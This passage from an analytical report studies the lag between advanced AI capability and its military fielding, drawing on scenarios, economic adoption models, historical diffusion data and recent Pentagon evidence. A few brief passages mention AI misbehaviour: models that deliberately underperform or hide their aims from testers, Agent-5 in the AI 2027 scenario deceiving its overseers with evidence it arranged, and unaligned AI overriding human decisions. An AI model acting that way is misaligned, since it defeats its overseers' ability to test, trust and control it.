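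The submarines in this example still take decades to plan, build and retire, which implies a constant lag for them. That lag leaves the Navy exposed if an adversary can field the new sensors sooner than the Navy can replace its boats. If sensors also took decades to get into service, the submarines would stay hidden for much longer than the state of the science suggests. A single lag for "the military" would not capture this, because the balance of power can shift when a system with a short lag threatens one with a long lag.

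### Why sceptics expect less, or expect it later

Some sceptics doubt that a military could win easily even after fielding AGI. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, published by Perry World House, expects real but limited advantages. An AGI might find the best possible gamble, as Germany did when it attacked France through the Ardennes in 1940, but the attack could still fail. Intelligence alone would not get it past a well-prepared defense, and it could not remove the threat of nuclear retaliation or reliably hack a system that has no outside connection. *AI 2027* includes a similar limit on hacking, at least early in its scenario, when American cyberattacks in February 2027 fail to do serious damage because China has disconnected its main AI site.

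These points concern what a fielded system can achieve, so they are compatible with any lag. Weisiger makes two other points about the lag itself. The first versions of a military AGI would probably have blind spots that an enemy could exploit, which would add a period of repair after the first deployment. In a war between advanced militaries, no platform would survive for long, so an AGI-equipped force would need constant resupply.

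For systems that an enemy destroys quickly, fielding at useful scale means sustaining a high enough rate of production. If a factory delivers r systems a year and each lasts τ years on average, the number in service settles at r × τ. At 150 aircraft a year, the planned capacity of Anduril's Ohio factory, and an illustrative wartime life of six months, a force would settle at 75 aircraft and never reach the 1,000 the Air Force wants. Keeping 1,000 in service would take 2,000 a year. Better software shortens the lag only if it raises the production rate or helps the aircraft survive. *AI 2027* addresses this problem with robot factories, but both sides build them, so each would also destroy the other's weapons faster.

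*The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025), also from Perry World House, treats AGI as an information technology that, like the first computers, has a military effect only once someone connects it to hardware or infrastructure, such as a jet or a pipeline. Dumbacher also points out that testers would have to allow for models that deliberately underperform or hide their aims, a problem that gets worse as AI improves. Every functional form discussed so far assumes that more capable AI shortens each stage or leaves it unchanged. If more capable models are harder to test, the testing stage gets longer as A rises, and the total lag could start rising again once the other stages are short. The race ending of *AI 2027* avoids this delay only because the overseers accept reassuring evidence that Agent-5 has arranged for them.

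*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from CNAS, a national security think tank in Washington, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. It concludes that AGI would not automatically give either superpower dominance. A state would have to apply it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes this could prove unworkable. The report lists new military capabilities as one of five ways AGI might shift power, along with economic growth, influence over information, loss of control over the AI, and effects on politics. It also notes that AGI may not arrive at a discrete, observable moment, in which case there would be no clear date from which to measure adoption lag.

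CNAS gives no lag in years in its summary, but one recommendation implies a minimum. It advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. That would be poor advice if AGI gave China an unbeatable military within weeks, so CNAS must expect, or at least hope, that China would take longer to turn AGI into military power than the United States would take to steal the system and put it to use.

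The longest lag comes from a historical comparison between AI and electricity. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe point out in *Engines of Power* (2021) that most theories of military innovation concern narrow inventions such as aircraft carriers, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity, which changed armed forces in many ways at once. Using electricity as a case study, they argue that the effects of such technologies are broad but delayed, that many come indirectly through gains in civilian productivity, and that countries with a strong industrial base in the technology benefit most. If AI followed the same course, the lag would be decades, and it would depend more on industry and skills than on how good the best model was.

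The main objection to Ding and Dafoe's analogy, as to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison to electricity, is that an AGI could do much of the work of its own adoption. The analogy holds better for AI that falls short of AGI, and for the parts of adoption that need new plant and equipment. The emphasis on industry is still relevant to AGI because the fast scenarios also depend on factories. They assume that AI can build an industrial base in a year or two, while the electrical industries Ding and Dafoe describe took much longer to build.

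### The diffusion crux

In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues treat this disagreement as a "diffusion crux", a question whose answer would change many people's forecasts. The slow-diffusion position is that institutions and infrastructure hold AI back however capable it is, while the opposing view is that sufficiently capable AI will help deploy itself. They leave the question open. Language models did the study's primary drafting, so it is more useful as a guide to the two positions than as expert testimony for either.

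*AI 2027* falls partly on each side, since AI speeds up its own deployment in weapons while regulation still slows medicines. For military fielding, the general question therefore narrows to whether a government that feels threatened will waive its own rules, and whether factories can then keep up with the designs. The scenario's short lag requires both. Ding and Dafoe's history is more relevant to the factories.

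In the table, "inferred" marks any date or lag that the source does not state.

| Scenario or account | Capability date | Fielding date | Implied lag | Implied form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | November 2027 (Agent-5) | 2029 | 14 months to 2 years (inferred) | Threshold, waived rules and industrial bootstrapping |
| Aschenbrenner | Superintelligence by about 2030 | None | Months, if the leader must act before its rival catches up (inferred) | Threshold |
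| Zweibelson | Within a decade of 2026 | At once, for strategy | About zero | Zero lag |
| *AI 2040*, Plan D | Early 2031 (superintelligence) | 2032 or early 2033 (inferred) | 13 to 24 months (inferred) | Same as *AI 2027* |
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | 2035 (top-expert AI) | About 2040, for nuclear control | About 5 years (inferred) | Set by trust, not capability |
| AI Futures Project's model and updates | Mid-2028 to mid-2032 (medians for the automated coder) | None | None | Stops at capability |
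| OpenAI's submarine example | 2030 (tenfold faster sensing research) | None for sensors | Decades for submarines | Constant lag |
| Weisiger | None | None | No figure | Floor set by resupply (inferred) |
| Dumbacher | None | None | No figure | Testing may slow as AI improves (inferred) |
| CNAS | AGI assumed | None | Longer than a theft takes (inferred) | None specified |
| Ding and Dafoe | None | None | Decades (inferred from electricity) | Long lag set by industry and skills |

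## What economic models assume about adoption lag

Most economic models of advanced AI forecast output, wages or growth, and were not designed for armed forces. Forecasters still borrow the models' adoption assumptions because these are written as equations, whereas readers have to infer the lag in a narrative scenario from its dates. Each model has a definition or equation that determines when AI that could do a task actually does it. If that definition or equation doesn't include capability, better AI can't speed up adoption in that model.

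### Tasks that AI "could readily" automate

Much of this work goes back to a 2023 report by Tom Davidson for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Davidson estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. He calls this period takeoff. In his model, progress depends on effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them.

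A task meets the definition once AI "could readily" automate it. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from the necessary engineering and workflow changes, and could finish them within a year if they made them a priority. The definition therefore allows up to a year for adoption at every capability level. A task can meet it even if no organization makes the changes.

Davidson lists the missing deployment lags among the model's limitations. Lags affect the result because AI that does research speeds up development of the next AI. In the best-guess case, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI does none of the work and about 5 years if it takes over tasks without delay. A realistic lag would give a figure between these two. When Davidson varied all the inputs, the median takeoff was about 3 years, with a tenth of the runs taking less than 0.8 years and a tenth more than 12.5.

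A forecaster who uses the three years to date military change therefore assumes an adoption lag close to zero. Davidson warned against this reading by separating capabilities takeoff, the improvement of AI itself, from impact takeoff, the growth of its effect on some part of the world. Davidson expected capabilities takeoff to take about three years. If the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend, Davidson expected it to take about ten years to go from actual use in 20 percent of economic tasks to actual use in more than 95 percent.

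Together, these two numbers imply that the lag gets longer during takeoff. Suppose the economy starts using AI for 20 percent of tasks two years after AI could do them. It would then reach 95 percent in year 12, nine years after AI could do everything. The lag would have grown from two years to nine because AI's capabilities grew faster than organizations adopted them. Some of the increase may come from the kind of task, since the last tasks people hand over could be the ones they are most nervous about.

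Davidson gave three reasons for the slower impact. New technologies such as computers usually take decades to affect economic growth noticeably, workers and organizations that AI would replace will try to block it, and people will be cautious about handing over decisions even when they have good evidence that the AI is safe. But Davidson held this view weakly and described how the lag could collapse. Superhuman AI might quickly get past barriers that had stopped weaker systems, for example by persuading regulators in good faith that wider use would cure diseases. AI companies might also keep their best models for their own research until further gains became hard to find, then release them all at once. If AI is not aligned, its impact could grow faster than its capabilities, because it could override human decisions about where to use it.

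Together, these reasons describe a threshold, with slow adoption up to roughly human-level AI and possibly much faster adoption beyond it, but the model's equations include none of them. The three-year figure also dates from 2023, when Davidson's median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043. Forecasters now give much earlier dates. Davidson found that takeoff would be faster if such AI were easier to build, so the earlier dates suggest a shorter capabilities takeoff, which would leave even less time for adoption to keep up.

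### GATE and the cost of scaling up

The research organization Epoch AI put similar ideas into a full model of the economy, which Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) describe in *GATE*. Its central equation gives the share of labor tasks that AI can automate, f, as a function of effective compute, C. With logarithms to base 10, it is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (1 − log(C₁/C)/G)

Here f₀ is the share of tasks already automated at the start, C₁ is the effective compute needed for full automation, and G is the number of tenfold increases between the point where AI starts to automate more tasks and C₁. Below that range the share stays at f₀, and above it the share is 1. If f₀ is 10 percent and G is 4, AI with a hundredth of C₁ can do 55 percent of tasks.

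Compute and automation carry the same date in this equation, so AI can start on a task the moment it becomes capable of it. How much it then produces depends on the number of "digital workers", which is the computing power available for the task divided by the amount that one digital worker needs. The delays in *GATE* come from scaling up:

- Adding chips or other capital costs more per unit the faster the economy does it.
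- Tasks complement each other, so the ones AI can't do hold back total output.
- Displaced workers either move freely to other tasks, which is the default, or can't move at all.
- Land or natural resources can be in fixed supply, and waste heat eventually limits computing.

More capable AI does not directly weaken any of these frictions, but it has one indirect effect. The largest model can do tasks slightly too hard for it if it uses extra computing power each time it runs, and this extra requirement disappears as training runs grow. The same chips then supply more digital workers, so AI reaches useful scale on its hardest tasks sooner. In terms of adoption lag, *GATE* has no delay before first use, and better AI can somewhat shorten the delay before large-scale use.

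The model's omissions matter more for fielding than the frictions it includes. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues say they left out regulation that restricts the automation of some occupations, the time people need to retrain, and companies' strategic decisions about when to deploy. The model also doesn't distinguish between cognitive and manual tasks, so writing flight software and flying the aircraft to test it would each be automated at whatever compute level the task's difficulty implied. A forecaster who used the model's automation dates as fielding dates would leave out most of the 12 years in GAO's average for major weapons programs.

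### Adoption on a fixed timetable

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* does include a separate adoption lag. In this stress test of the financial system, AI capability grows exponentially and the share of tasks that AI could do, s(t), rises with it. Firms automate only a fraction d(t) of those tasks, where

d(t) = d₁ / (1 + exp(−κ(t − t₀)))

The ceiling d₁ is 0.8, t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half its ceiling, and κ, the speed of adoption, is 2. The automation actually in use is d(t) × s(t). It changes over time at the rate

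s × (rate of change of d) + d × (rate of change of s)

Capability enters the model only through s. Better AI gives firms more tasks to automate but doesn't change t₀ or κ. If a breakthrough doubled s overnight, automation in use would double too, but firms would still reach half of the adoption ceiling at t₀. With κ at 2 and time in years, adoption takes 2.2 years to rise from a tenth of the ceiling to nine-tenths, whether capability grows by 5 percent a year or by 40 percent, two of the growth rates in the stress test.

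Because d(t) applies to all automatable tasks alike, the equation implies that firms adopt AI for a newly automatable task immediately, at whatever fraction the curve has reached. If the lag is the time from AI mastering a task to adoption reaching half the ceiling, a task mastered three years before t₀ has a three-year lag. The lag shrinks by a year for each year later that AI masters the task, and is zero from t₀ onward. A plot of lag against AI capability would show a steep decline, even though capability did not cause it.

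One feedback loop in the paper speeds up the replacement of workers. When workers lose income and spend less, profit margins fall, and firms replace more labor to cut costs. This acceleration comes from weak demand rather than better AI, and it doesn't shift the adoption curve.

The model could easily let capability change the speed of adoption. On a logistic curve, the logarithm of d/(d₁ − d) rises by κ every year, and going from a tenth of the ceiling to nine-tenths requires a total rise of about 4.4, which we can treat as the baseline work. If κ grows at a rate k as AI improves, the time needed is ln(1 + kW)/k, the same as the accumulated-work lag, with W equal to 4.4/κ at the starting speed. For κ = 2 and k = 0.5, the time falls from 2.2 years to 1.5. For a slower curve that would have taken ten years, it falls to 3.6. Assuming a fixed timetable therefore makes little difference for fast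 adopters but a large one for slow adopters such as militaries.

The logistic shape is also questionable. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that technologies don't spread logistically when measured by how intensively people use them as well as how many people have them. If only possession were measured, a force with an AI model in every headquarters would count as fully equipped, even if hardly anyone used it.

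### A fixed speed is not a fixed lag

Even if better AI never speeds up adoption, faster progress at the frontier can shorten the lag. *Taking AGI Literally*, by the economist Tom Cunningham, uses a calculation of this kind to answer the objection that AGI would take 20 years to spread. Suppose actual output closes 3.5 percent of its gap to potential output each year, a half-life of 20 years. If AGI makes potential output double annually, potential output is 32 times its starting level after five years. By then actual output has more than doubled, and soon it too doubles almost every year.

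This is the Nelson–Phelps model, in which adopters close a constant fraction of the gap between potential and actual output each period. The table shows the long-run lag at this adoption speed for different growth rates of potential output.

| Growth of potential output | Actual as share of potential | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year | 63% | 23 |
| Doubles every five years | 20% | 11.6 |
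| Doubles every year | 5% | 4.4 |

The lag falls from 23 years to 4.4 with no change in how adoption works, though actual output is then only a twentieth of potential. This result also assumes that adopters can absorb more new capability every year, since closing 3.5 percent of the gap takes twice as much work when the gap doubles. That may be possible for software, but a shipyard that can build two submarines a year will not build four because the best possible submarine has become twice as good.

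### Paying for faster adoption

In other models, the speed of adoption depends on how much people spend on it. Diego Comin and Mark Gertler used this idea to explain swings in productivity that last for decades. In their model, inventors create new technologies, and adopters then pay to turn them into something firms can use. If Z is the number of technologies in existence and N the number in use, then

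N next year = 0.97 × [N + a × (Z − N)]

The factor 0.97 accounts for the 3 percent of technologies that become obsolete each year. A waiting technology has a probability a of coming into use within a year, so the average wait is 1/a years. Comin and Gertler set a to 0.1 in normal times, for an average wait of ten years, because studies of past technologies had found median lags of about 8 to 12.5 years.

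Spending on adoption raises a, with diminishing returns. Adopters spend until another dollar adds only a dollar to the expected gain from using the technology instead of waiting. In a boom, a usable technology is worth more, so they spend more and the lag shortens. Comin and Gertler estimated that a 1 percent rise in spending increases a by about 0.9 percent. If that held for large changes, doubling the spending would cut the average wait from 10 years to 5.4. They admit the estimate is crude, since it comes from a simple regression on one type of adoption cost.

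This model doesn't include AI capability, but it could be added in two ways. Better AI could make new technologies more valuable once in use, which would justify more spending on adoption. It could also do some of the adoption work, so that each dollar achieved more. In the model, adoption already makes further adoption somewhat easier, because spending is more effective when more technologies are in use, though this benefit shrinks as the economy becomes more complex.

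Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2016), in *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*, applied a similar mechanism to the Great Recession. They concluded that a significant part of the fall in productivity that followed came from the economy's own response to the downturn. On that account, adoption can slow because money is short, even when the technology is no worse. A forecast that models AI adoption lag from capability alone would miss this kind of slowdown.

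### Two centuries of adoption lags

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, using data on 166 countries. They rarely had a record of when a country first used a technology, so they inferred the date from how its use grew. Growth is fastest just after a technology arrives and then levels off, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply must have started recently. They estimated that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent, and that Japan adopted them in 1901.

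The average lag was 47 years and the median 35. Differences between technologies explained 54 percent of the variation and differences between countries 18 percent. The method gave usable estimates for about two-thirds of the country–technology pairs. For most of the others, it estimated that adoption began more than ten years before the technology was invented.

These lags run from a technology's invention anywhere to its first adoption in a given country. They exclude the time the country then takes to reach wide use, which Comin and Hobijn treat separately. In their theory, the long-run lag is proportional to ln(1 + B)/γ, where B measures barriers to adoption and γ is the growth rate of productivity at the frontier. A bigger market doesn't shorten the lag, because it raises the costs and benefits of adoption equally. AI could shorten the lag by lowering the barriers or speeding up productivity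 growth at the frontier. Comin and Hobijn's 2006 version of the study, which covered fewer countries, linked long lags mainly to poor schooling and a lack of openness to trade.

AI forecasters are most likely to borrow the finding that lags have been getting shorter. Technologies invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years faster on average. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended the work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found that lags fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones. According to *Does technology spread faster than ever before?*, a summary from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, steamships took 117 years to spread around the world and 4G mobile networks took two.

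### Why a fall over time doesn't show an effect of AI

AI capability cannot explain most of this decline in adoption lags, although AI did improve during the last part of the period. Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003, and they found that lags fell at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so lags were already falling long before AI could help anyone adopt a technology.

Schooling, trade and communications also improved over those two centuries, and newer technologies could build on older ones. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) attributes the recent speed to digital infrastructure that was already in place worldwide. A new app needs only phones that people already own, whereas a phone network needed poles and wires across a continent. The technologies themselves also differ, so comparing railways with the internet can't show how fast a railway would spread today.

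Some of the decline may also come from the data, which stop in 2003. The sample would include a country that took 60 years to adopt the telegraph, but the longest lag it can record for a technology invented in 1983 is 20 years. The slowest adopters of recent technologies are therefore missing, which makes the average lags for those technologies look shorter than they will turn out to be.

A forecaster who attributed the whole trend to AI would still predict a slow decline in lags. If the fall from 50 years to 15 had happened entirely between 1950 and 2000, lags would have shortened by about 2.4 percent a year. With k = 0.024 in the accumulated-work formula, a project that takes ten years at the baseline rate would take 9.0 years. Anyone who expects AI to cut fielding times to a fraction of today's is therefore predicting a departure from this trend. To show that AI capability affects lags,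 a study would need to compare similar systems, begun at about the same time, whose developers had access to AI of different quality.

### What carries over to a military

Fink and colleagues divide the usual explanations for S-shaped adoption into two groups. In the first, potential adopters differ in size, skills and other characteristics, so the technology becomes worthwhile for them at different times. In the second, they react to each other, by learning from earlier users, finding less profit left as rivals adopt, or hurrying to be first. A military is one buyer, so differences between adopters are mostly irrelevant to its decision to purchase. A curve that averages over thousands of firms, like the one in the stress test, gives little guidance on when one ministry will sign a contract.

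*GATE* assumes that a single planner allocates everything. This is its weakest assumption as a description of a market, but it is closer to the truth for a defense ministry. However, the planner has perfect foresight unless the user switches on uncertainty, and never has to wait for a legislature. Davidson's test applies poorly to militaries for a similar reason. A company may be able to reorganize a workflow within a year if it makes this a priority, but a military office that faces up to two years of security approval cannot. At any given capability level, AI could therefore "readily" automate fewer military tasks than civilian ones.

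Markets also adopt technology faster because slow firms shrink or close, which makes the average firm more modern even if no single firm changes its habits. A slow military keeps its bases and most of its budget until it loses a war. Lags estimated from civilian data therefore include a selection effect that hardly operates on armed forces in peacetime, so using them for militaries will tend to underestimate how long fielding takes.

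Secrecy weakens learning between adopters. One service may repeat another's mistakes because the first project was classified, and allies may share even less. Secrecy also distorts measurements of adoption lag. A military could field an AI system years before outsiders hear of it, and a lag measured from a public announcement would miss any time when the capability existed only in a secret laboratory.

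Comin and Gertler's seems the most useful of these models as a starting point for a military, if one replaces profit with the danger from rivals. The value of fielding a system then depends on what the other side has, and spending on fielding rises when the other side gets ahead. This means AI capability can shorten the lag even if AI does none of the work of fielding. If a rival's AI improves, a frightened legislature may pay for a second production line and more test crews, and the next system arrives sooner.

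In an arms race, AI capability, threat and spending all rise together, which makes the elasticity of fielding speed with respect to capability even harder to estimate. An estimate from such a period might not hold after tensions ease. Two militaries with identical AI could also have very different lags if only one felt threatened.

Japan's history suggests how much a country can change its own adoption lag. Comin and Hobijn found that Japan was far slower than other industrialized countries to adopt steam and motor ships. After the political revolution of the 1860s set off its industrialization, Japan came to adopt other nineteenth-century technologies as quickly as those countries did, and twentieth-century technologies about as quickly as the United States. Other countries had access to the same inventions throughout, so better technology alone can't explain why Japan caught up.

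## What the evidence says about AI and fielding delay

No military has published the cleanest test of whether better AI shortens fielding, which would be to start two similar programs on the same day, give one of them better AI, and compare when they finished. Most of the evidence is dates and officials' estimates from 2024 to 2026, when AI improved quickly. At a doubling time of 131 days, METR's time horizon grew nearly 300-fold between the start of 2024 and December 2026.

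AI can't have been speeding up security approvals for new software at anything like k = 0.5 per year. If k had been that high since early 2024, any work that AI can speed up would now go more than four times as fast as it did then, a change that should show up even in rough data. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer still says these approvals can take up to two years. At k = 0.5, an approval that takes two years now would have taken more than eight in early 2024, which nobody reported at the time.

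This doesn't refute the smooth form, because A should measure the AI an office actually has. The Pentagon gave its whole workforce a leading commercial model only in December 2025, so its offices have had little time to get faster. How quickly new models reach offices therefore matters a lot.

### How quickly new models reach the Pentagon

In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, told its digital and AI office to arrange for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. It made meeting that deadline a main criterion for buying models. It also set up a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

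Fielding delays have varied. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and to the Pentagon on the same day, May 19, 2026, according to a CNAS essay whose author works for Google. ChatGPT took much longer. OpenAI announced in February that it would bring ChatGPT to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In June it expected to launch in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but the launch came on August 31.

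When ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's generative AI portal, staff got GPT-5.4, while the newer GPT-5.6 was due "soon", according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Other federal users had been able to use GPT-5.4 since June, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*.

| Product | Clock starts | On GenAI.mil | Lag |
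|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Public release, May 19, 2026 | May 19, 2026 | None |
| GPT-5.4 | Access for other federal users, June 2026 | August 31, 2026 | At least 2 months |
| ChatGPT, any version | OpenAI's announcement, February 9, 2026 | August 31, 2026 | Nearly 7 months |

The Pentagon therefore met its 30-day target for one model and missed it for another within about three months. The difference probably has little to do with the models' capability. Gemini had been on the platform since December, so Google was updating an already approved product, while OpenAI needed a separate, secure version of ChatGPT. A former defense official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) called such preparation "arduous". One agency builds the environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

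If most of the delay was this one-off work, GPT-5.6 should have followed within weeks. That speed-up would come from the approved platform rather than the AI running on it, so it would only resemble bootstrapping. An approved email system makes the next email upgrade easier in the same way. AI would be the cause only if something like the Pentagon's pilot of AI agents for compliance work made approvals faster.

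Some delays had nothing to do with engineering or capability. The Pentagon planned to add Anthropic's Claude to the platform too, but Anthropic wanted contract terms barring Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. In August a federal judge ruled the Pentagon's actions illegal.

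Putting a model on the platform is also only part of fielding it. GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users, out of more than 3 million staff, include everyone who has joined since the launch, according to the news site MeriTalk, even people who tried it only once. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that weekly total in September, and it is a better sign of regular use. That scale is surely useful for office work. However, Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they don't want to use the platform's models for combat, so GenAI.mil's adoption is weak evidence of how soon a force could fight with a new model.

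GenAI.mil is one of seven "pace-setting projects" in the strategy, and three of the others directly concern fighting. Another, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". All seven were due for a first demonstration within six months, by July. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon missed that deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August. A slip of a few weeks is weak evidence, since a demonstration after eight months would still be fast by Pentagon standards. Still, the Pentagon has so far been better at distributing software than at showing new ways to fight with it.

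### Maven and speed in use

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to detect objects in video and is now a platform for finding and ranking targets. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, cites an intelligence official's figures for how many targets Maven can process a day. The number was under 100 before computer vision, 1,000 with computer vision, and 5,000 after Claude was added.

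These figures measure speed in use, meaning how much work a system does once a force has it. That can be unrelated to fielding speed, which is how quickly the next system reaches its users. For example, a radio that carries fifty times as many messages as the old one may still take twelve years to buy.

The figure of 5,000 targets a day is misleading even as a measure of military effect. The United States struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its 2026 war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. This is another example of the weak-link problem, because something other than target processing must have limited the pace, perhaps aircraft, munitions, approvals or a shortage of targets worth hitting.

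Maven's fielding delay depends on which endpoint is used. The first version was in live use in under a year, while the large-scale use seen in Iran came about nine years after the project began. Some of the trouble along the way was political. In 2018, for example, Google decided not to renew its Maven contract after thousands of employees protested.

Data on how long each new language model took to get from public release into Maven would be more useful. If later models went in faster while the approval process stayed the same, that would be direct evidence of a shrinking lag, but Steckler says only that the integration was recent. The fivefold gain from adding Claude does suggest that Maven has a high ρ, the fraction of later AI progress that an installed system captures in Tewari's model. A military with such a platform can benefit quickly from a better language model, but building the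 platform takes years.

Officials who use AI for other work give a more mixed picture. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes an Army intelligence adviser who said in November 2026 that AI had "earned its place" in recognizing targets, but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". The Air Force's deputy chief information officer said AI should assist people rather than replace them. Such uneven progress is consistent with the smooth form, in which AI takes over tasks one at a time. It would also be consistent with a threshold that AI hasn't reached, if analysis turned out to be the task delaying all the others. Neither official claimed that AI had made fielding faster.

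### Eight barriers to autonomous drones

Steckler asks more directly what slows fielding, using autonomous drones as the example. The study draws on Steckler's years as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces, defense companies and universities. Steckler sorts the obstacles into eight groups and considers what would happen to each in a total war with a military equal such as China.

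| Barrier | One of Steckler's examples | Effect of total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry the computers that better models need | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army spent a decade treating drones as helpers for helicopter pilots | Gives way after a slow start |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices shared responsibility for buying one drone | Much faster |
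| Political obstacles | Congress stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | American drones depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Output rises, but key components stay scarce |
| Testing and evaluation | An unmanned helicopter needed six years from first flight to clearance | Faster, with a minimum standard |
| Integration | Units received new drones with no guidance on how to use them | Still complex, however urgent |
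| Oversight | A commander must approve the use of force | Some steps speed up, but human approval remains |

Steckler concludes that total war would reduce most, but not all, of these barriers. Better AI would affect them differently. It could help directly with the technical problems, the paperwork part of bureaucracy and, through simulation, some testing. It could do much less about scarce rare earths, votes in Congress or an officer corps that built its careers on helicopters. Judging by these barriers, war seems likely to speed up fielding more than better AI would, at least if the AI still needs people to approve its plans and carry them out.

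The study doesn't show how much stronger, because it doesn't estimate how many months of delay each barrier causes. If technical problems caused most of the delay, better AI could shorten the lag a great deal even if the other seven barriers stayed the same. The interviews may also overstate the role of bureaucracy, since people who try to sell or introduce new weapons see a lot of it.

One of Steckler's examples isolates the institutional part of the lag. The Army began work on a new physical fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in 2025. It didn't have to wait for technology to mature or build a factory, yet the change took about as long as an average major weapons program takes to reach its first units. This casts doubt on the view that engineering accounts for most of the usual 12 years.

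Two drone programs show how much fielding times vary even when the available AI is similar. The Replicator program, launched in 2023, was supposed to deliver thousands of drones within two years but had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. The LUCAS attack drone got its contract in summer 2025 and was flying in combat less than a year later. LUCAS copied a proven Iranian design and had a small manufacturer, while committees from the military services chose Replicator's aircraft. With differences like these, researchers could detect an effect of AI on fielding times only if the effect or the sample were large.

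Combat can also slow adoption. In one case, during the 2024 fighting with Houthi forces off Yemen, a US warship's captain put off installing an AI software update that was ready. The captain had doubts about using it in battle and preferred a familiar system.

### Ukraine's two-week approvals

Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system. Steckler reports that this can now take as little as two weeks, which is 26 to 52 times as fast. This compares an old average with a new best case, so the typical improvement is smaller, but it is still the largest acceleration in this evidence.

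Ukraine's drone approvals got faster because the country was fighting for survival and little is lost when a drone fails. AI capability doesn't explain the change, since people still fly most of the drones. One soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That attitude would be reckless with a nuclear submarine, or with an autonomous weapon that might fire on its own side.

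In 2021, an observer of Ukraine might have counted a year of approvals as part of the floor. Better AI might never have shortened that year, but the war eliminated most of it. Forecasters who hold the floor constant are therefore also assuming that the threat will stay constant. The Ukrainian case also shows that a war can produce a drop in delay that looks like the effect of a capability threshold.

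Other stages didn't shrink as much. Ukrainian soldiers say a new pilot of a first-person-view drone needs about three months to become minimally effective, more than six times as long as the quickest approval. Better AI might let units field a new drone after less training, because a less skilled pilot could do the job. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Nobody seems to have measured the saving in training time, and Ukraine still trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

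Complex aircraft took a long time to field even in an existential war. The United States agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine would get F-16 fighters, an old and thoroughly tested design. The first ones arrived 15 months later, and pilots needed several more months to use them consistently.

### Faster fielding or less checking

A military can shorten the lag by skipping some of the work as well as by working faster. In May 2025 the Pentagon sharply cut the staff of the office that oversees weapons testing. GAO found that the cuts reduced the office's ability to oversee the 173 programs then on its list. Troops could now receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

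Oversight of AI itself is also understaffed. In October 2026, GAO reported on the office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI. As of February 2026, the office had filled only three of its ten authorized positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

Understaffing could lengthen or shorten the lag. A system that needs an office's approval waits longer when there are fewer reviewers, but one that can go ahead without a proper review arrives sooner. Skipping tests reduces the baseline work W, while better AI raises the speed-up s. Both shorten the lag, so a forecaster who had only delivery dates and saw lags fall after 2025 might credit AI with a drop caused by the staff cuts.

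Skipped work may also cause delays later. Lockheed won the contract for the THAAD missile defense system in 1992, but the Army didn't receive its first system until 2008. Lockheed blamed rushed development for years of failed tests. For AI models, Kane and Chaudhry argue that cutting evaluation to 30 days could be self-defeating, because operators will avoid a model if nobody has identified how it fails. Measuring lag to regular use, rather than to delivery, would capture this delay.

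### Civilian adoption of chatbots

Civilian data are much better. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025) compares ChatGPT with technologies such as electricity, telephones and microwave ovens. The time such technologies took to reach 70 percent of American households fell from around 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. Epoch AI extended these trends to 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and compared the predictions with actual weekly use.

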